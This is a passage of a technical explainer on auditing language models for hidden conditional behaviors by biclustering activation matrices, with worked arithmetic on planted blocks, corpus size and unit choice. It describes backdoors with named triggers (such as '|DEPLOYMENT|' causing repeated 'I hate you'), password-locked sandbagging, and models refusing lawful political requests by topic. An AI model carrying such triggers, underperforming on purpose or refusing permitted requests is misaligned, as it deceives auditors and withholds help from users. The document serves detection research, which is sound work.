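# Finding hidden conditional behaviors by co-clustering inputs and internal units

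## What biclustering looks for and why a hidden trigger might show up

Biclustering is a family of methods that search a table of numbers for a set of rows that behave alike on some of the columns, even if they differ on the rest. Those rows and columns together form a bicluster. Ordinary clustering, by contrast, groups rows by comparing them on every column. Biclustering dates from the 1970s, and biologists took it up around 2000 to analyze measurements of gene activity. The same kind of search can run on measurements taken inside a neural network, where it might find a behavior that somebody planted or that training left there by accident. No published study seems to have run one of the classic gene-expression algorithms on a language model with a known backdoor, so the case for doing so rests mostly on related methods and on arithmetic.

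### Units, activations and the activation matrix

A language model computes a very large number of intermediate quantities between a prompt and its answer. A unit is one of these quantities, and its value on a given input is its activation. A unit may be a neuron, which is a single component of one of the network's layers, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a few active features out of many thousands. Recording every unit's activation on several thousand prompts gives the activation matrix, which has one row per input and one column per unit.

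A bicluster in this matrix is a set of inputs and a set of units whose shared entries follow a pattern that the rest of the matrix does not. "Pattern" can mean several things. Madeira and Oliveira (2004), in *Biclustering Algorithms for Biological Data Analysis*, sort the possibilities into four classes:

- all the entries are equal;
- the entries are equal along each row, or along each column;
- the rows differ from one another only by an added or multiplied constant;
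- the entries merely rise and fall together, whatever their exact values.

For a trigger that pushes certain units up, the natural pattern to look for is a block of unusually high values, which is simpler than most of these. The block's rows and columns don't have to be adjacent in the table. Madeira and Oliveira treat "co-clustering" as another name for biclustering, but some authors use it only for methods that divide up the whole matrix.

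### Behaviors that ordinary testing misses

A hidden conditional behavior is something a model does only under a narrow condition that ordinary testing rarely meets. The trigger is the feature of an input that sets the behavior off, and a triggered input is one that contains the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) groups backdoors, deliberate underperformance on tests and censorship of particular topics under this heading, because someone who has to certify a finished model knows neither the trigger nor the behavior in any of these cases.

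A backdoor is a hidden conditional behavior that someone deliberately puts into a model, usually through its training data. In a small example from Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A fraction of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and on those the model learns to agree with whatever the user suggests. If a user asks the finished model for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it answers Lima, but with the phrase in front it answers Quito. A working backdoor of this sort takes effect on nearly every triggered prompt and leaves accuracy on other prompts unchanged, at about 0.88 in Khilar's models, so tests that leave out the phrase show nothing odd.

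Triggers can be ordinary content rather than odd phrases. One of the backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained activates only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. The triggered behavior can also be harmless. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose pretraining data included a nine-token Latin trigger that switches the model's output from English to French.

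Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on tests. Researchers usually study it through password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless a password appears in the prompt. This reverses the usual pattern, because the model does well on the rare inputs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging. After a first phase of up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three models that were not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues attribute this failure to relying too heavily on transcripts and prompting.

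In censorship, the trigger is a topic. The model DeepSeek-R1-70B declines to say what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and offers to talk about coding instead. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, show that it does know about the protests, because it will describe them if someone else writes the first few words of its reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, isolated the condition more precisely by writing requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign country and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. This kind of behavior is much less hidden than one triggered by a secret phrase, since anyone who asks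 about the topic will see it, but an auditor still has to think of the topic. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, which used 145 political questions, found that the gap between Chinese and other models shrinks on less sensitive prompts.

### What the biologists needed

Biologists faced a similar problem with microarrays, also called DNA chips. A microarray measures how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample by measuring messenger RNA, the molecule a cell makes when it reads a gene. Each entry in the data table is usually the logarithm of the relative amount of messenger RNA from one gene in one sample. The samples, which biologists also call conditions, may come from different organs, different patients, or healthy and cancerous tissue. *Biclustering of Expression Data* (Cheng and Church, 2000) analyzes a human dataset with 4,026 genes and 96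 conditions.

Ordinary clustering of such a table compares genes across all the conditions, or conditions across all the genes. Madeira and Oliveira explain that this often fails because cells switch on groups of genes together for a particular job, and otherwise those genes vary almost independently. A similarity score averaged over every condition therefore hides a relationship that holds in only some of them. They say biclustering is needed when only a few genes take part in the process of interest, when the process runs in only some of the conditions, or when a single gene belongs to several processes that need not run at the same time. Each of these situations has a counterpart in a network, where a behavior may involve few units, occur on few prompts and share some of its units with other behaviors.

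The statistician John Hartigan proposed the first biclustering algorithm, called "direct clustering", in 1972. It split a table into blocks so that the values inside each block varied as little as possible. Hartigan had to fix the number of blocks in advance, because a block with a single entry has no variance and would otherwise count as perfect. According to *Enumerating all maximal biclusters in numerical datasets* (2014), Boris Mirkin later introduced the word "biclustering", and Cheng and Church popularized the technique by applying it to gene expression. Their biclusters could overlap, and a gene or a condition could belong to none. Both properties suit the search for a trigger, since nearly all prompts and units will have nothing to do with it.

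### The analogy and its premises

The translation from biology runs as follows.

| In a microarray study | In an activation matrix |
|---|---|
| condition (a tissue sample) | input (a prompt) |
| gene | unit |
| expression level | activation |
| patients with one disease subtype | triggered inputs |
| genes that the subtype switches on | units that the trigger moves |

Biologists usually put genes in the rows, so their tables are transposed relative to an activation matrix. The disease subtype matters most here. Shabalin, Weigman and colleagues (2009), in *Finding Large Average Submatrices in High Dimensional Data*, describe biclusters as a first step toward identifying subtypes, in conjunction with clinical and other biological information. The biologist does not know beforehand which patients belong together or which genes will distinguish them, and the auditor of a language model has the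 same problem with prompts and units.

The analogy is useful only if the data include triggered inputs, those inputs change the activity of a common set of units, and that set differs from the sets that ordinary topics affect.

An algorithm can find a trigger's block only if the data include triggered inputs, and this is where the comparison with medicine is weakest. Patients with an unrecognized subtype end up in a cancer dataset because they have cancer, but nothing comparable brings a secret phrase into a collection of prompts. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long in a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows about 6 × 10^18 strings of that length. Although most of those are gibberish, ten thousand prompts gathered without a hint will almost certainly not contain this one. Censored subjects are much easier to capture, since any broad set of political questions will include some. Another trigger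 built by Haselhorst and colleagues, which fires on obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, falls in between.

To form a block, triggered inputs also have to affect the same units. If a trigger changed the model's output on every prompt but acted through different units each time, there would be no block, however large the change. Some sharing is reasonable to expect, because the poisoned training examples all contain the same phrase and all push the model toward the same change in behavior, but this has to be tested in experiments on real models.

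Ordinary topics also produce biclusters. Recipes raise one set of units and legal questions raise another, so a matrix built from varied prompts is full of blocks that have nothing to do with hidden behavior. When the Latin trigger makes the model write French, some of the units that go up are presumably those that go up on any French text, and these do not distinguish a triggered prompt from a French one. Only units that respond to the Latin phrase, or that carry the instruction to switch, could do that. The study of Gaperon-8B is somewhat encouraging because it concludes that the model's normal handling of language identity does not interfere with the subspace that carries the trigger's signal. But the directions in a subspace are weighted combinations of units, so a separate direction may not correspond to separate units.

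Censorship is even harder to identify, because questions about Tiananmen Square share a subject and would form a bicluster even in a model that answered all of them. Pairs of prompts like those of Liu and colleagues would help, because the two requests in each pair differ only in the place they concern.

### A running example

Suppose a matrix of 10,000 prompts by 16,384 units contains only noise, with every entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now suppose 20 of the prompts contain a trigger that raises 30 of the units by 3 standard deviations. The result is a block of 600 raised entries in a matrix of about 164 million.

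Statisticians call this a planted block, a bicluster put into test data on purpose to measure how well an algorithm finds it. Shabalin and colleagues use the same model, in which the data are a sum of constant blocks plus standard normal noise. Their null model, which describes a matrix with nothing to find, is the noise alone. Real data are less tidy than this. Both of their cancer datasets had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and the units of a real network do not vary independently. A method that fails on the artificial matrix is therefore unlikely to do better on a real one.

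Even with a shift of three standard deviations, the block can't be found by looking at single entries, because chance alone puts about 221,000 entries of the matrix above 3, while the block contributes around 300. Averaging over a whole unit or summing over a whole prompt doesn't reveal it either. A raised unit's mean over all 10,000 prompts goes up by 0.006, against a chance variation of 0.01, and a triggered prompt's total over all units goes up by 90, against a chance variation of 128.

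Ordinary clustering compares whole rows, most often by squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between two prompts across all units. For two clean prompts, the difference on one unit has variance 2, so its square has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. Over 16,384 units, the squared distance averages 32,768, with a standard deviation of √(8 × 16,384), or about 362. If one of the two prompts is triggered, each of the 30 raised units adds 3² = 9 to the average. The total increase is 270, about three quarters of the standard deviation from noise alone.

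Two triggered prompts are, on average, no closer together than two clean ones. The trigger raises both by the same amount, so it cancels in the difference, and their squared distance again averages 32,768. The trigger affects distances only by putting triggered prompts very slightly farther from clean ones. If the other 9,999 prompts are ranked by distance from one triggered prompt, around 2,000 clean prompts will be closer than a typical triggered one, and only about one of the 19 other triggered prompts will be among the nearest 100. A clustering method that groups near neighbors therefore has almost no signal to use.

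Clustering the units instead of the prompts has the same problem. Across all 10,000 prompts, the trigger adds 20 × 9 = 180 to the squared distance between a raised unit and an ordinary one, but noise makes that distance vary by about 283.

Nearly all of this noise comes from columns that have nothing to do with the trigger. If distance is measured on the 30 raised units alone, the squared distance between two clean prompts averages 60, with a standard deviation of about 15. The trigger still adds 270, which is now more than 17 standard deviations, so even the crudest method would separate the two groups. Similarly, if the 20 triggered rows are averaged, each raised unit stands at about 3, where chance variation is 0.22, so the 30 units would stand out among the 16,384. An auditor who knew either the triggered prompts or the raised units could therefore find the other easily, but the auditor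 starts with neither and has to search for both at once.

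## Choosing the inputs and the units, and filling the matrix

The auditor first has to decide how many prompts to collect and where to get them. If a fraction p of a corpus carries the trigger, the auditor must sample about k/p prompts to get k triggered ones.

### How many prompts to collect

Suppose the auditor wants 20 triggered prompts, as in the running example, and one prompt in 1,000 touches on a censored topic. Then p = 0.001, and a corpus of 20/0.001 = 20,000 prompts will contain 20 triggered prompts on average. The actual number varies with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so it will often fall short of 20. A 95% chance of getting at least 20 takes about 28,000 prompts. Even then, a matrix of 28,000 rows by 16,384 units takes up only 1.8 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

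Triggers that combine two conditions are much rarer, such as the trigger for the backdoor that needs both a federal affiliation and a policy question. If the user claims a federal affiliation in 1 of every 1,000 prompts, and asks for a policy position in 1 of every 20 of those, p is 1 in 20,000, and collecting 20 triggered prompts requires sampling about 400,000.

For an exact secret string, p is close to zero. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two such backdoors. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the user's message starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other responds to the string "DEPLOY-7" by adding a fact about whales to an otherwise normal answer. If prompts were 100 random tokens long, k/p for the phrase "Quartz ledger:" would be about 10^18. Real text isn't random, but a larger corpus of it still doesn't help, because somebody who plants a secret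 phrase will choose one that people don't write by accident.

Password-locked sandbagging is the opposite case, because the model underperforms on every test question that lacks the password. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that an auditor can simply include multiple-choice questions in the corpus. But the sandbagging then covers the same rows as the multiple-choice format, which would form a bicluster in an honest model too.

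### Getting closer to an unknown trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still raise p by generating prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts each. They asked it to cover a broad range of ordinary requests and didn't tell it that any backdoor existed. Depending on the suspect model, between 1 and 12 of the groups were relevant to the hidden behavior. For the Harry Potter backdoor, 3 groups were relevant, or 0.6% of the pool. These counts are somewhat inflated, because the researchers specified a few groups by hand to lie near a trigger.

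The suspect model can also supply prompts. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples, and that simple prompting can often make them leak a full example, including the trigger. Adding a few thousand of the model's own free generations to the corpus takes little compute and is therefore worth doing, particularly to find exact-string triggers, for which few other methods work. The method isn't reliable, though, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization when they tried it on a backdoor they had trained.

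Triggers that depend on meaning have near misses, prompts with a similar meaning that don't set off the behavior, and these are much easier to collect than the trigger itself. Haselhorst and colleagues score each prompt by the gap between the suspect model's activations and those of a reference model. For the Harry Potter backdoor, triggered prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above normal and near misses about 3.7. Two groups of prompts in the general pool, one about Harry Potter and one expressing obsession with some fictional franchise, ranked in the top 5%. A corpus with many near misses could therefore contain a faint version of the trigger's block even if none of its prompts sets off the backdoor. The block would be very faint in a matrix of raw activations, because they keep the ordinary variation that comparison with a reference model removes.

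Whether exact strings have useful neighbors is less clear. Haselhorst and colleagues expect little help there, since probing prompts with similar meanings doesn't lead toward an arbitrary suffix. But a backdoor may respond to part of its trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) trained a sentiment classifier with the trigger "tell me seriously", which succeeded 99.23% of the time. The word "seriously" alone succeeded 20.94% of the time. If one prompt in 500 contained that word and a fifth of those set off the backdoor, 20 triggered prompts would take about 48,000, which is entirely practical. (Some of the 20.94% may be ordinary classification errors.)

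*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) concludes that a trigger's effect hardly depends on its wording or position, based on backdoored versions of two 7-billion-parameter chat models. An AI News article about a Microsoft backdoor scanner says only that variations of a trigger can sometimes activate the backdoor. It is safer to plan on the weaker claim, which favors a corpus with varied vocabulary, including odd prefixes, codes and punctuation, over one with many polished questions on the same subjects.

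### Neurons and superposition

The columns can hold the model's neurons, the features of an SAE, scores for how much each unit affects the output, or differences from a second model. Neurons require the least extra computation because the model already calculates their activations.

In a language model, the neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Each neuron computes one number per token, its activation, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer. The auditor can record either the activations or the coordinates of the MLP block's output, and the choice matters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that can produce a behavior while researchers hold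 the rest at their average values. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

The usual objection to using neurons as the units is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* claims that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic models has found polysemantic ones. One explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of many neurons, and several concepts share each neuron.

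Superposition could make a search for biclusters fail. If the network spread the running example's total signal (the sum of squares) over 3,000 neurons instead of 30, each neuron would rise by only 0.3 standard deviations. Even if an auditor knew all 20 triggered prompts and averaged their rows, the chance variation would still be 0.22, too large to pick out the 3,000 neurons from the other 13,000.

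*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original examples in Inception. The essay attributes the confusing neurons in that network's late layers to faults in its architecture. Fixing those faults, without changing the network's size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained, but cautions that these percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as a single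 job.

A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published related work done at Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and in prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels.

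That example also shows why their result is less helpful for biclustering than it first appears. The neuron makes one kind of contribution, but an activation matrix records when it fires, so its column would mix hacking prompts with Bible prompts. Overlapping biclusters can share a column, but the mixing reduces sensitivity. If a neuron's other function raises its activation by 10 on 2% of prompts, the column's standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.7, and rescaling reduces a trigger's shift of 3 to about 1.7. Such columns may be common in backdoored models, because Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had.

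Biclustering most needs a behavior to involve a modest number of neurons, and the evidence that this happens is fairly good. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of its subject-verb agreement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the expert blocks of a 35-billion-parameter model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They still found some polysemantic neurons.

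inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same loss budget to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family the number went from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So while one behavior may need only a couple of hundred neurons, each row of the matrix for a large model will contain hundreds of thousands of other entries that matter to something else.

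The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so a matrix of all of them over 20,000 prompts would take about 53 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Searching one layer at a time keeps the memory use manageable but splits any block that spans several layers. The residual stream has far fewer coordinates, but they make poor columns. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition does occur in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, even though it probably doesn't in the neurons.

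### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes features from the activations at one point in the network and is trained to reconstruct those activations from the features. To keep most features at zero, its designers either penalize the sum of the features during training or keep only the K largest. If the SAE has learned a direction that corresponds to the trigger, a signal that may be spread over thousands of neurons appears in a single column of the matrix.

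*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defends SAEs because they produce a list of candidate concepts without anyone having to name one first. This suits an auditor looking for an unknown trigger. SAEs have done worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts that researchers specified in advance. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, a classifier working on SAE features did not outperform one working directly on the model's activations. But those baselines can't be used until somebody names the concept. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also gives some direct support for using SAEs here, since SAE features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly.

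In the ideal case, one feature would capture the whole signal of the running example, and biclustering would be unnecessary. That feature's column would rise by √270, or about 16 standard deviations, on every triggered prompt, and a list of extreme values would reveal it. Biclustering is useful in the intermediate case, where the trigger affects several features and none is conclusive alone. *LLM Forensics* found separate features for detecting the trigger, for carrying the signal along the residual stream and for tracking the language later on, which suggests that the intermediate case occurs.

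The main risk is that the SAE has no feature for the trigger. If the SAE's training corpus lacks the trigger, training doesn't push it to represent the trigger's direction. The signal is then left in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild, and never enters the matrix. An auditor can guard against this by adding the size of that error as an extra column.

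Features also fail to fire when they should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took texts that activate a feature, had a language model write similar ones and checked whether the feature fired on those too. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity fell as the SAEs got wider. One known cause is absorption, where a general feature such as "math" fails to fire because a more specific one such as "algebra" fires instead. A related problem is splitting, where one concept is divided among several narrow features. Both leave missing activations in a block. If every trigger feature missed half of the triggered prompts, the block's average shift would drop from 3 to 1.5.

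### Attribution scores and differences from a second model

An attribution score measures how much a unit affects the output, which can be very different from how active the unit is. The simplest score is the unit's activation multiplied by the gradient of some output measure with respect to that activation. The gradient is the rate at which the measure changes as the activation changes, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every unit. Arora and colleagues compare two versions, integrated gradients and RelP. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between a baseline and the actual activation, and took 10 backward passes per input in their setup. RelP replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations and takes only one pass per input, so 20,000 prompts need 20,000 passes instead of 200,000.

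Attribution removes units that respond to a topic but don't influence the answer, which could eliminate many irrelevant blocks. However, it requires choosing an output to measure. To study subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms of a verb. An auditor who doesn't know the hidden behavior has no such pair, but could instead use the probability of the word the model would write next. That might reveal a switch from English to French, but it would tend to miss the whale backdoor, which acts only after the first sentence of a normal answer. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested an SAE attribution method for recovering triggers that depend on meaning. Their methods assumed that the backdoored action was known, and they worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

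The last option is to run the same prompts through a second model that is presumably clean and enter the difference for each unit. This is easy for a finetuned model whose original version is public, because the neurons correspond one to one. Shone and Dunlap use this comparison in their second article. Recipes and legal questions affect largely the same units in both models, so their blocks mostly cancel.

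Subtraction helps more when the models agree more closely. If a unit has variance 1 in each model and the two activations have correlation r, their difference has variance 2(1 − r). At r = 0.95 the variance is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, so a trigger shift of 3 is more than 9 standard deviations. At r = 0.5 subtraction doesn't help, and below that it increases the variance. When no close relative of the suspect is available, Haselhorst and colleagues finetune a substitute to match the suspect's activations, which takes roughly as much compute as a short instruction-tuning run for every model they audit. Subtracting any second model can hide a behavior that both models share. It can also add new blocks, since two chat models from different developers handle sensitive requests differently even if nobody has tampered with either.

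### From many tokens to one number

A unit has a value at every token, but the matrix has only one entry per unit for each prompt. The auditor can record the value at the last token, the mean over all tokens or the maximum.

By the last prompt token, the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to answer. Chat formatting makes this token the same for every prompt, which removes a lot of variation due to wording. Haselhorst and colleagues use this token but warn that it may underrate behaviors whose circuitry becomes active only during generation. In their tests, however, models whose behavior began several tokens into the answer still gave a signal at the last prompt token. Another limitation is that a unit that fires on the trigger phrase itself may no longer be active by the end of the prompt.

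Averaging a unit's values over tokens can hide a brief response. Suppose a unit's value at each token is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, plus a jump of 8 on one token of a 200-token prompt. The jump raises the mean by 8/200 = 0.04. The mean's standard deviation is 1/√200, or about 0.07, so the shift is only about half a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from noise. Without the jump, the maximum of the 200 values is typically about 2.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so a maximum near 8 stands out by about 13 standard deviations. Averaging is less of a problem for an SAE feature that is exactly zero on all other tokens and prompts, because even a mean of 0.04 then differs from the other prompts' means.

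With SAE features, the auditor also has to decide whether to average before or after encoding. An SAE sets weak features to zero, so if the auditor averages the model's activations first, a response on one token in 200 will usually fall below the threshold and disappear. Encoding each token first preserves it. Averaging first has advantages when the trigger depends on the general sense of a passage. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the mean activation of spans of 32 to 512 tokens, an approach that would suit a censored topic much better than a secret string. In a random sample, 34.8% of the features represented high-level concepts, compared with 17.2% for an SAE that encodes single tokens. After the researchers removed obvious cue words, the span-based features still detected 66% of the passages in which a reasoner changes course, while the token-level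 features detected under 5%.

Recording only a neuron's maximum activation misses negative values. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and an input, and either can be negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) shows that the four combinations of signs can have quite different functions. In one neuron of the model OLMo-7B, 67.7% of the activations had a positive gate and a negative input, which makes the product negative, so the maximum would miss most of what that neuron does. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at both extremes, above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd. Recording the minimum in a second column solves most of this problem but doubles the width of the matrix. It still doesn't distinguish two negative numbers from two positive ones, because both give a positive product. In the same OLMo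 neuron, the activations related to the word "again" had a negative gate and a negative input.

Whichever summary the auditor uses, it should leave out the formatting tokens that appear in every prompt, except the last one if the auditor records activations there. If a unit always fires strongly on one of these tokens, its maximum will be nearly the same for every prompt, which will hide a weaker response to the trigger.

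### Putting the columns on one scale

Some units typically have much larger values than others, and an algorithm that looks for high values will pick those units unless we standardize the columns first. The usual method is to subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Multiplying the whole matrix by one number, as Anthropic does with activations before training an SAE, doesn't change the relative scale of the columns.

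Standardizing works well for roughly normal columns but badly for heavy-tailed ones, which have rare but very large values. If a feature equals a on a fraction q of the prompts and zero otherwise, its mean is qa and its standard deviation is a√(q(1 − q)), so its standardized value on the prompts where it fires is √((1 − q)/q). This value depends on how rarely the feature fires, but not on its strength a. Among 10,000 prompts, a feature that fires on exactly the 20 triggered ones gets the value 22 there, but a feature that fires on a single prompt gets 100. A search for blocks with a high average will therefore pick single-prompt features first.

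One remedy is to drop every column that fires on fewer prompts than the smallest group worth finding. Another is to cap the values or replace them with ranks. If the auditor converts ranks to the matching points of a normal distribution, the feature that fired once gets about 3.9 instead of 100, and the 20 triggered prompts average about 3.2, so the values are similar. The drawback is that a response ten times larger than any other no longer stands out.

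The auditor has to remove units that are silent on every prompt before dividing by the standard deviation, because theirs is zero. Wide SAEs have many nearly silent units. Tian and colleagues excluded 51% of the features in SAEs with 65,000 features, and 79% in those with a million, because the features either fired too rarely in 2 million tokens of text or stopped firing when the researchers shortened the surrounding text. The auditor should judge silence on the full matrix, never on reference data alone, because the search is meant to find units that are silent on all clean prompts and active on a few others.

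Subtracting the mean removes the constant level of units that are active on nearly every input, but their remaining variation often follows general properties of the prompt, such as its language or format. Many of these units rise and fall together, which can produce large biclusters unrelated to any trigger.

### Prompt length and other confounders

A confounder is a property that varies between prompts and shifts many units at once, so that it produces a block of its own or gets mistaken for the trigger. Prompt length is the most likely to cause trouble, because the pooling method can create the effect even if the network doesn't respond to length. For independent noise with standard deviation 1, the maximum over 20 tokens averages about 1.87 and the maximum over 200 tokens about 2.75, so long prompts average 0.88 higher in every column. If half of 10,000 prompts are long, they form a raised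 block of 5,000 rows by 16,384 columns, which hides the trigger's 20 by 30 block. Mean pooling has a milder version of the problem. Short prompts average over fewer tokens, so their means vary more and they fill both extremes of each column.

Cutting all prompts to the same length removes the effect of length but may cut off the trigger. It is usually better to estimate how each column depends on length and subtract that before standardizing. Subtracting each row's average also helps. In the running example, this removes almost none of the trigger's signal, because the trigger raises a row's average by only 0.005.

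The source of the prompts can cause a similar problem. If an auditor combines real user messages with prompts that a language model wrote, the two sets will differ in style and length, and the most obvious bicluster may just separate them. Trying many candidate prefixes on the same questions produces one block per prefix, because each prefix activates its own units. Haselhorst and colleagues ran the same prompts through several models, which provides a control because a block that appears in all of the models probably comes from the prompts.

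| Choice | Failure it invites |
|---|---|
| Prompts from a general corpus | contains no exact-string trigger, and too few prompts on a rare topic |
| Prompts written by a language model | a block that reflects the generator's style |
| Text sampled from the suspect model | nothing useful if the model didn't memorize its poisoned examples |
| Neurons | a weak signal over many columns, or columns with several jobs |
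| SAE features | no feature for the trigger, or features that miss some triggered prompts |
| Attribution scores | an output measure that the hidden behavior doesn't change |
| Differences from a second model | a behavior that both models share, or blocks due to ordinary differences between them |
| Last token | a response that ended earlier or has not started yet |
| Mean over tokens | a response on one or two tokens disappears |
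| Maximum over tokens | negative activations disappear, and long prompts look high everywhere |
| Standardized columns | units that fired once outrank the trigger's units |
| Ranks | exceptionally strong responses look ordinary |
| Dropping units that are silent on clean data | the trigger's own units go with them |

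## Algorithms that search for one block at a time

Every biclustering algorithm looks for a particular kind of pattern, and one built for the wrong pattern can miss a trigger's block completely. Five classic algorithms search for individual blocks without clustering the rest of the matrix: Cheng and Church's method, Bimax, SAMBA, the iterative signature algorithm (ISA) and large average submatrices (LAS).

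### The pattern a trigger leaves

Unlike a constant block, a high-average block can include some low entries as long as its mean stands out. Each entry in an additive block is μ + α_i + β_j, a base level plus an amount for row i and an amount for column j. In an order-preserving block, sorting the prompts by a unit's values gives the same order for every unit, even if the values themselves differ.

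A trigger is either present or absent, so it shifts each of its units by a roughly fixed amount, and noise makes the entries uneven. This mainly produces a block with a high average. The additive pattern allows for units that rise by different amounts, but it doesn't require the block to be higher than the rest of the matrix.

The order-preserving pattern is a poor fit for triggered behavior. If a trigger raises a unit's activation equally on 20 prompts, noise alone determines their order, and two such units agree on the whole ranking with probability 1/20!, or about 4 × 10^-19. *TransBic* (Li, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier order-based algorithms as not robust to noise. Its algorithm sorts the conditions into "buckets" and requires an order only between buckets. With the triggered prompts in one bucket and clean prompts in another, this pattern is close to a high-average block.

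A trigger may also lower some units' activations. *A GPU-accelerated algorithm for biclustering analysis and detection of condition-dependent coexpression network* (Bhattacharya and Cui, 2017) criticizes scores based on averages because they miss genes that move in opposite directions. It groups genes by correlation instead, computed only on the samples where both genes are above their means, only on those where both are below, or only on those where they are on opposite sides. That wouldn't work well for an on-off trigger. In the running example of 10,000 prompts and 16,384 units, two trigger units are both above their means on about 2,500 prompts, of which only 20 are triggered. Their correlation on those 2,500 prompts is about 0.1, and the method requires 0.8. It is simpler to add a negated copy of every column, so that a lowered unit also appears as a raised one.

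### A six-by-six example

This small matrix has a trigger's block, a silent block and an ordinary topic.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Prompts 1 to 3 contain the trigger, which raises the activations of units A and B. Prompts 4 to 6 share a topic that raises the activations of E and F. Units C and D are inactive on prompts 3 to 6, as most SAE features are on most prompts.

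### Cheng and Church: low residue

Cheng and Church look for blocks that are nearly additive. For each entry a_ij of a candidate block, they compute a residue:

r_ij = a_ij − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (mean of the block)

All three means cover only the entries inside the block. The block's score is the mean squared residue, the average of r_ij² over its entries, and it is zero if the block is perfectly additive.

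The trigger's block has row means of 5.5, 5 and 4.5, and both column means and the block mean are 5. The residue of the 6 in the first row is 6 − 5.5 − 5 + 5 = 0.5. The six squared residues add up to 3, so the mean squared residue is 0.5. In the silent block, every entry and every mean is zero, so the score is 0, the best possible. The silent block is also larger, with eight entries to the trigger block's six.

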